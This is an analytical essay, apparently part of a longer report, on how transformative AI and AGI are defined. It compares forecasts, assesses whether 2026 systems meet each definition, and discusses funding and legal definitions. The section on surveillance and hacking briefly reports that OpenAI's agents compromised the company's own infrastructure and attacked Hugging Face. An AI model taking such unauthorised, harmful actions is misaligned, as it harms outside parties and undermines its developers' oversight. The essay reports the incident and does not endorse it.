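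The two groups were not exactly the same people, but they came from the same pool and AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents cannot plausibly explain a gap of 69 years. The difference between the two events cannot explain it either, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, which would make the second date no later than the first, or close to it. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same puzzling order.

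AI Impacts does not know why the answers differ but suggests several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, but not the HLMI question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or imagined firms replacing people, although the instructions for both questions were to ignore adoption.

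The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked, even when the event is the same. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the event, and half gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the first method gave a 50% chance by around 2040, 17 years away, and the second by around 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers with equal weight.

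The forecast date also depends on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2116 date is particularly sensitive to these choices because it lies 93 years after the survey. Respondents who answered only about the next 50 years gave no direct estimate for it, so their contribution comes from extrapolating the fitted curve.

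Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. The median forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two venues to six but found that this made no notable difference. The 13-year shift is therefore good evidence that researchers changed their minds in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

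### A platform, a panel and an automated coder

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about AGI, each defined by specific tests. The "weakly general" system must hold a convincing text conversation, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game. The "general" system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam and programming questions, and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. On Metaculus's question list of July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one.

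These questions are much easier to judge than "a transition comparable to the industrial revolution", but they test something less important. An AI could automate most research even if it couldn't assemble the model car, and an AI that passed every test might change very little.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, uses its panelists' opinions to decide whether AGI has arrived. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) set out the institute's plan to survey computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. Its 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050 for experts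 and 2047 for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

Readers can easily misread a question about what a panel will say. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Its report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. After critics objected, the institute restored the wording of the question, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share and the probability can differ greatly, because someone sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be sure that most of the panel would reject it.

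The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Whether an AI meets this definition depends almost entirely on what it can do, but this is hard to judge because no company is likely to face that exact choice. Researchers in the 2023 survey would have found the automated coder a strange first milestone. When AI Impacts asked them for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other kind.

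The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports central dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The title means "Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?", but the project reserves "AGI" for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Readers of the headline would therefore attach the automated coder's date to a much more capable system.

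| Event | Who gave the date | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train a transformative model becomes affordable | Cotra's model | 2020 | 2052 |
| Transformative AI, with a lower bar for ability | Cotra's own judgement | 2022 | About 2040 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 1,714 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 774 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |
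| Automated coder | AI Futures Project's model | December 2025 | May 2031 |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project's model | December 2025 | July 2034 |
| Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| First weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
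| First general AI | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |

None of these rows is directly about when AI will be in wide use or when a revolution in living standards will show. A date for transformative AI in the strong sense requires a date for ability plus a guess about how long adoption will take. If the first general AI arrived in October 2032, wide use would come in about 2042 with Alexander's ten years for adoption, or in about 2052 if adoption took 20 years, as it did for personal computers.

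### Which comparisons are fair

A comparison is informative if only one thing differs between the two forecasts. Several pairs come close to this.

| What mainly differs | Pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and context of the question | Every task and every occupation, 2023 | 69 years |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years | HLMI, 2023 | 17 years |
| Year of the survey | HLMI, 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
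| Difficulty of the event | Metaculus's two questions | About 4 years |
| Difficulty of the event | Automated coder and superintelligence | About 3 years |
| Type of respondent | Experts and superforecasters, 2026 | 3 years |

The largest gap in the table is between two descriptions of nearly the same event, whereas raising the threshold from an automated coder to superintelligence adds only about three years. The table does not support a general ranking, because the respondents and dates vary between rows. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so the two groups of Metaculus forecasters may not match exactly. Still, the table shows that surveys can differ by ten or fifteen years without their respondents disagreeing about AI.

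Comparing Metaculus's 2032 with the expert panel's 2050 is much less fair. The panel's AGI needs no robot, but it must outperform strong professionals in every occupation it covers, and most of the panel must agree that it does. The 2050 date also leaves out the futures in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% (half of 80%), so the median moves even later. If we state Cotra's forecast as the panel does, counting only the 78% of cases in which the computing becomes affordable before 2100, her median moves earlier, from 2052 to about 2046.

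The AI researchers of 2023 and the superforecasters of 2026 both gave 2047, but they were forecasting different things. The researchers were forecasting when machines could do every task, including physical ones, and the superforecasters when a panel would agree about mainly non-physical work. The two groups also answered nearly three years apart, so neither forecast confirms the other.

The speed of progress determines how much the height of the bar matters. If ability grows g-fold a year and one definition demands r times as much ability as another, their dates differ by

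ln r / ln g years

Cotra's long-horizon model needs 100,000 times as much computation as her short-horizon model. At the 3.6-fold annual growth she expected, that is a difference of nine years. At 10.7-fold annual growth, it is less than five.

The same thing happens with the automated coder. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described a simple forecast based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2 and guessed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. In this forecast, the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Requiring an uplift of 40 instead adds only five months. Uncertainty about current uplift matters far more. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound,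 reaching 20 would take almost four years.

Faster progress brings the dates for different AI capabilities closer together. It does less to shorten the time that hospitals, courts and factories need to reorganise, so more of the difference between forecasts comes from whether transformative AI is defined by what it can do or by its effects.

The AI Futures Project also found that some of its members had forecast when a milestone would actually happen, while others had forecast when it would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Since the 2026 update, all their dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They judged that progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

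By November 2026 the project's dates had moved again. The project's newest update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The project expects an automated coder to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but the two are different events.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI able to fully automate AI research has somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, while the AI Futures Project thinks it more likely than not. Both forecasts are about the same event and year, but the project assumes that nobody slows AI down. Mowshowitz states that condition for his expectations for the end of 2028 but not for his 2027 figure, so some of the disagreement may be about the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

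## Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definitions

Forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 think the systems of late 2026 are already close. The newest include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale on 17 November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These systems meet the weakest definitions of transformative AI but fail all three conditions of Karnofsky's Definition #2, some by much wider margins than others. Much of the evidence comes from the two companies, which study their own staff and sell the products.

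### Science

The science condition requires an AI invention to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. None has yet, so the remaining question is how close AI has come to developing a technology alone.

Companies have measured this most closely in AI research. In September Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which it compiled from Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. At AL5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved.

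By Anthropic's count, AI collaborated with people or led the work in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development in August. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, the only level that matches what Karnofsky meant by "unaided". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

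OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the six months before the announcement, they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

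The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures for its agents, whose success rates varied widely by task. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Its researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

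In an independent test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions. On a six-point scale, one got 2 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

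The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most colleagues the team polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they failed on judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Its AI reviewer never accepted a draft, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, and the agent added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

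The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written them, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. A rerun of one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The bigger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much AI development depends on open-ended questions. Much of it may consist of improving a known score, and agents already beat experts at some such tasks.

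Newer models still seem weak at judgement. On 20 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

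### Faster research with people in charge

AI can speed up research a great deal without working alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. Using a combined score from many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

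The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about risk. METR's own 2025 trial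 had found such self-reports unreliable, since experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when the tools of the time had made them 19% slower.

Doubling the pace of research may still matter more than whether AI can do it independently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold concerns speed, so a company can cross it while people still direct every project. Such an acceleration would not satisfy the science condition while any human step remained.

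Mathematics is the field where AI comes closest to working alone, because a computer can check many answers and proofs without human help. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. But mathematicians wrote the benchmark's problems, and a person or another AI would still have to turn a theorem into a technology.

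### Jobs and wages

AI does not meet the labour condition by share of jobs, because too many jobs involve physical work, and no robot can do the whole job of a farm labourer, a cleaner or a nurse. Software might meet it by share of wages, but even software that did all office work flawlessly would fall just short if the world's wages were divided among occupations as America's are.

The systems of 2026 cannot do office work flawlessly, though opinions differ on how far off they are. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length doubles every 3.6 months. METR's older tasks were too short to measure such models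 well, and the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support his claim that the gap is large. Its agents complete fewer than half of the real tasks that would take its researchers two to four hours, and a working week is at least ten times as long. METR can check most of its tasks automatically, but a colleague's request is often vague, and it may take weeks to find out whether the result was any good.

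A fair reply to Naam is that researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so success rates at work can rise more slowly than ability. For the labour condition, though, success at work matters more than benchmark scores, because the AI has to do the job without help. If an agent succeeds at 46% of its tasks and its failures are independent, it gets three tasks in a row right about one time in ten. People also make mistakes, but they usually notice more of them than agents do.

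Results on office work outside research are better but still uneven. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test of finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that the new Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so an employer would still need to supervise its work.

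Cost is a smaller obstacle in well-paid work. According to OpenAI, its median researcher in October used about $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. That works out to about $420 for an agent's eight-hour day, or a little over $50 an hour. The true average is probably higher, because a median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend, which is ten times as much. Even so, the cost is in the range of professional pay in rich countries, though it is many times what most of the world's workers earn.

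### Hiring

The labour condition concerns ability, so employment figures cannot show whether AI meets it, but they show an effect on hiring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that researchers studying Anthropic found junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. However, the company tripled in size within a year and hired more technical staff in total. The researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, caution that much of what the company does would not work across the economy.

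The same study shows how much the agents still depend on people. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of a session waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for each hour an employee worked.

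Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' Japanese article *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026) reports that AI had cost employees their jobs at only two of these firms, although five others had dismissed people who refused to use it. About two-thirds had cut hiring because of AI, and ten had hired more. Most of the value came from doing more work or giving better service, and less from cutting costs. The interviews are weak evidence about firms in general, because these are paying customers who agreed to talk to their supplier. They do suggest that any early loss of work falls mainly on job seekers, which redundancy figures would miss.

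### Surveillance, weapons and hacking

The AI-centred technology condition lists surveillance and autonomous weapons, and governments already use AI for surveillance and in war. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a mobile app used by police in China's Xinjiang region and found the system behind it flagged people for investigation for reasons as minor as using too much electricity. The Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target.

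Drones have changed the war in Ukraine more visibly. In 2025 a senior Ukrainian legislator attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to them. But most of these drones had human pilots, and AI at most steered some of them over the last stretch to the target. This suggests that cheap aircraft drove the change more than AI did.

Hacking may be the nearest candidate, though Karnofsky did not list it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure in the same incident in which they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level of its internal risk scale. The company temporarily shut down part of its training system and restricted Astra to more secure environments. So far this has changed how AI companies work but not relations between states.

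The condition is therefore unmet, but this conclusion is less certain than those for the other two. Governments hide their most capable systems, and nobody can yet know whether a regime that uses AI to watch its people has become permanent.

### The three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level requires the potential for practically irreversible change in one important domain. AI's effect on software development probably qualifies. Engineers at Anthropic submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, though the researchers who counted them note that more code is not necessarily better code. Programmers could go back to writing everything by hand, but it is hard to imagine a group with the will and the money to make the whole industry do so. AlphaFold also qualifies, because the 200 million protein structures already published can't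 be taken back.

Their middle level requires the potential to change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Anthropic's customers use AI in every field of office work, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. This breadth makes the potential credible, but the actual change is much smaller. In most of the 58 firms, people do more of the same kind of work as before. Present systems therefore meet the middle level if we judge them by potential, as the revised scheme does, but not if we judge them by their effects so far. The top level also depends on potential, and forecasters dispute the evidence for it.

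The growth threshold leaves less room for argument. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, a tenth of the rate that Davidson calls explosive. Rapid change inside AI companies hardly affects this figure because the companies are small relative to the economy. If AI made an industry that accounts for 1% of output five times as productive, and people bought the extra output at the old prices, world output would get a one-time gain of about 4%, or about one percentage point a year if spread over four years.

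Productivity statistics can lag behind a new technology, so ordinary growth in 2026 does not prove that AI's potential effect is small. Cotra's version of the test allows for this lag by assuming that AI is widely used. I doubt that current systems would pass even then, because agents that spend most of their time waiting for people cannot double an economy in two and a half years.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

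When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, some people took it as the arrival of AGI. Their main evidence was its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures how well AI learns new tasks, launched the test in March, when no leading model had scored much above 0.5%.

The foundation published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works, and 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare all companies' models. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the label.

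Both scores are correct. They differ because the two sides can define the system differently. If Astra is the model alone, the standard software gives a fairer comparison. If Astra is the product that a customer uses, its memory features are part of it, and using them is like a person taking notes. Most definitions of AGI don't specify which one to evaluate. Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because a system can do well on puzzles and still have poor judgement about which research to pursue.

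The label makes little difference to Astra's effects, which people can measure whichever side is right. An employer can count the hours the system saves, and a government can count the jobs that young people no longer get. These measurements have problems too, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows. People who disagree about them can collect more data, but that would not settle whether memory software is part of a mind. OpenAI replaced the disputed model with GPT-6.2 Astra within three months, before the argument was over.

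### Whether present systems are "eventually transformative"

Some forecasters believe that existing AI would transform the world even if progress stopped. Suppose AI development had ended in November 2026 and firms spent the next few decades learning to use what they had. Epoch AI estimates that people could do about 34% of American work tasks remotely, which is a generous ceiling on the share that software could take over. If software eventually did all of those tasks, output would be 1.5 times as large if no task could replace another, and 2.3 times as large if tasks could replace one another only to a limited extent (σ = 1/2).

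Either figure exceeds the 32% by which British GDP per head rose between 1800 and 1850, but both are far below the twentyfold rise in living standards that eventually followed the industrial revolution. So the view is plausible if the standard is the early decades of that revolution, and much less plausible if it is the whole of it. The ceiling also assumes that today's software could take over all remote work, which is a strong assumption because today's agents fail at most half-day research tasks. But the calculation omits any speed-up in science, which might add more than automating office work.

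Many people who hold the view mean that present AI would help to build its successors. This drops the thought experiment's assumption that progress has stopped, so the claim becomes a forecast about future AI. That forecast depends on whether agents acquire the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found they lacked.

### The verdicts

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a figure that a company reported about itself.

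| Definition | Main evidence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose business use: any noticeable change in a firm | About two-thirds of 58 Anthropic customers cut hiring because of AI† | Met | High |
| Horowitz: more than one task, short of superintelligence | The same models write code, do mathematics and analyse spreadsheets | Met | High |
| Narrowly transformative AI | Five times as many code changes per engineer at Anthropic†; AlphaFold | Met | Moderate |
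| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level | Use in every field of office work†, but little reorganisation so far | Met by potential, not by effects | Low |
| Definition #2, science | AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and did none of it alone†; graders rejected both papers by agents | Not met | High |
| Definition #2, labour | 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours†; no robot that can do most physical jobs | Not met | High |
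| Definition #2, AI-centred technology | Police and military use; attacks by AI agents | Not met | Moderate |
| Definition #1: a revolution-scale transition | No break in long-run trends of welfare or output | Not met, though it may have begun | Moderate |
| Explosive growth of 30% a year | World growth of about 3% | Not met | Very high |
| "Eventually transformative" in the strong sense | A ceiling of 1.5 to 2.3 times present output from remote work | Probably not, without further progress | Low |
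| AGI | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model | Disputed | Low |

The verdict on science is the most likely to go out of date without the public knowing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part in the company's research. The first AI to do a whole research project alone would probably do so inside a company, some months before anyone outside could test it.

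## The definition in funding, policy and law

No AI system of 2026 is transformative in the strong sense, but Coefficient Giving is already spending heavily to prepare for such a system. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A funder can act on a definition that no system yet meets, but a regulator usually can't, because officials have to decide whether a rule covers a particular system.

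### How the definition directs money

A funder who uses the strong sense compares causes by their largest plausible outcomes. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year and that there is a 10% chance of an AI transition so badly handled that it halves this figure. The expected loss is $5 trillion a year, about 17 times the loss from an ordinary problem that is certain to cost $300 billion a year. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is still $500 billion a year. The ordinary problem's expected loss is larger only if the chance of the bad transition is below about 0.6%.

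This calculation leaves out how much a grant can change. If a dollar achieves ten times as much on the ordinary problem, the bad transition still ranks higher at 10% but far lower at 1%. Nobody has good evidence about that ratio. A health charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bed nets prevent, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s may wait years for any result, and may never learn whether its grants helped if nothing goes wrong.

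The definition also gives funders a reason to make large bets. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose definition of transformative AI keeps Karnofsky's threshold. The funder therefore pays for some of the research that estimates how close the threshold is. That doesn't make Epoch AI's figures wrong, but it is relevant when judging them.

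The head of this grantmaking gives four reasons for now expecting transformative AI sooner: rapid progress in what AI can do, the rise of coding agents, revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and daily experience of using AI. All four concern AI's abilities or sales. None is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which could hardly be observed before it happened. So although transformative AI is defined by its effects, the decision to spend faster is based mostly on AI's capabilities.

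### How Coefficient Giving uses the term now

Open Philanthropy's wording varies between programmes. In a call for projects that train people for the field, it wrote of progress in AI that leads to changes "at least as large as those brought on by the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions". UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (March 2026) repeats this wording under the funder's new name. The wording is a little stricter than Karnofsky's "comparable to". It also applies "transformative" to progress in AI rather than to a particular system, so it avoids the question of which model set off the transition.

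Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, used the definition to decide who could apply. The funder excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, and explained that "in other terms" it wanted proposals about impacts on the scale of transformative AI. These conditions differ. A plan for sharing the wealth from explosive growth would concern an impact of that size without concerning a catastrophe, while stopping an engineered pandemic from killing 100 million people would prevent a catastrophe that Muehlhauser guesses is too small to reverse the industrial revolution.

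A separate programme now funds work on the less catastrophic outcomes. Mousa (2026) announced it in a June forum post, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, as funding for projects that prepare poor countries in particular for a world changed by AI. Coefficient Giving's full version, which has the same title, offers $10–30 million for work on outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". One of its scenarios is explosive growth. In another, AI takes over call-centre and software work that poor countries have relied on to develop, and their tax revenue from wages shrinks. That could be a disaster for those countries and still be a much smaller change than the industrial revolution, so the programme's use of the term includes some outcomes between the strong and shallow senses. The programme does not accept projects that simply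 use AI as a tool in clinics, schools or farms, which rules out the loosest meaning.

In a reading list of staff writings, Open Philanthropy describes transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence *and* dramatically alter the course of civilisation. This adds a condition about ability that Karnofsky deliberately left out. Open Philanthropy also says that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree. The page for its main AI fund, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, reports more than 570 grants but doesn't define "transformative AI".

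The variation in definitions causes few problems for a grantmaker, because its staff read every application and can ask the applicant what a phrase means. But it matters to anyone who quotes the funder's views on when transformative AI will come, because the programmes don't all use the term for the same event.

### Machine minds and nearer harms

For strategic planning, the main advantage of Karnofsky's definition is that people can prepare for advanced AI without agreeing on whether machines can think. Officials may need that help more than researchers do. Krafft and colleagues, cited in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, found that policymakers tend to define AI by humanlike performance and researchers by technical function. An official waiting for a humanlike machine could easily overlook a system of cameras and classifiers that changes who holds power.

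But questions about minds can still matter when assessing AI's effects. EA Funds, another funder that uses the term, includes digital sentience among the neglected subjects its *Transformative AI Fund* will support, although it expects to make few such grants. If AI systems could suffer, running billions of copies might be one of the most important consequences of AI. We would then need to answer the question Karnofsky set aside to judge the size of the transition.

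Critics object that a term defined by the scale of the industrial revolution draws attention away from nearer harms. It does, partly by design. A discriminatory hiring program will not cause a second industrial revolution, and a group working on such programs could not have got funding from Coefficient Giving's governance programme. A private funder can reasonably specialise in this way if others fund work on nearer harms. A government cannot leave that work to others, so a ministry that organised its whole AI strategy around the strong sense would neglect people it has a duty to protect.

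Some of the most serious problems also do not fit the division between near and extreme. Maas lists AI tools for designing biological agents, military AI that could contribute to nuclear escalation, and AI surveillance that strengthens authoritarian governments, and notes that many people think existing systems may already contribute to such dangers. An official who sorts problems into "today's harms" and "transformative AI" could not clearly place any of these in either category.

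Karnofsky wrote the definition to justify spending money twenty years ahead, so it does not imply that there is nothing to do until AI crosses the threshold. Coefficient Giving also acts early. Its health programme, for example, would pay for clinical trial networks in poor countries now, because they take years to build and would be useless if they arrived after the new drugs. The related complaint that such a high threshold suggests waiting is a natural misunderstanding, because in most rules a threshold is the point at which somebody has to act.

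Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and auditors. The comparison supports acting early but is weaker than it looks, because crash investigators can apply what they learn from each accident to later flights, whereas there may be only one transition to transformative AI. In that case, the institutions would have to learn mainly from smaller incidents beforehand.

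The term can also make the transition sound inevitable. Maas warns that terms for future kinds of AI, such as AGI, may shift debate from whether to build them to how to cope when they arrive. The same concern applies to transformative AI, since talk of "navigating" it suggests that it is on its way. Karnofsky originally wrote "*potential* future AI", but most later versions of the definition omit "potential".

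### What a legal definition has to do

A statutory definition determines which systems the law covers and what the responsible agency may do about them. Maas takes six criteria for such definitions from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A legal definition should not be overinclusive or underinclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

If a legislature required a licence for "transformative AI" and copied Definition #1 into the law to prevent disasters, the law would be overinclusive, because the definition covers good transitions as well as bad ones. An AI that made clean energy almost free would need the same licence as one that could keep a dictator in power forever. The law would also be underinclusive, because it would not cover a system that helped terrorists kill ten million people. Those deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity and would not change long-run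 trends.

The definition is also imprecise, since people can reasonably disagree about what is "comparable" to the industrial revolution and which measures to compare. It would not be practicable, because an inspector enforcing it would have to determine what caused a change in civilisation.

Maas points out that in many countries judges interpret the words of a law by their widely shared ordinary meaning, which may not be what specialists mean. Muehlhauser found that most newcomers took even the full definition to mean something much smaller. If a legislature used "transformative AI" in a law without defining it, a judge would probably settle on the shallow sense, and a law meant for AI that radically changes the world might end up covering call-centre software.

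The definition clearly meets only one criterion, flexibility. It doesn't mention any technique, chip or quantity of data, so technical progress cannot make it obsolete.

Maas adds a requirement from other writers that officials should be able to tell whether a rule covers a model before its release, and ideally before anyone builds it. Definition #1 fails this requirement completely because it depends on what the world does with a model. The labour condition of Definition #2 does better, but testing a model on the jobs of 2016 would be an enormous task, and the condition ignores dangers unrelated to replacing workers.

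### Two legal terms that failed

These criteria can conflict, as two of Maas's historical cases show. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it initially defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. The threshold was precise, and any engineer could check whether a machine met it. But ordinary computers kept getting faster, and the government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The controls became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they may have harmed national security by holding back the American computer industry.

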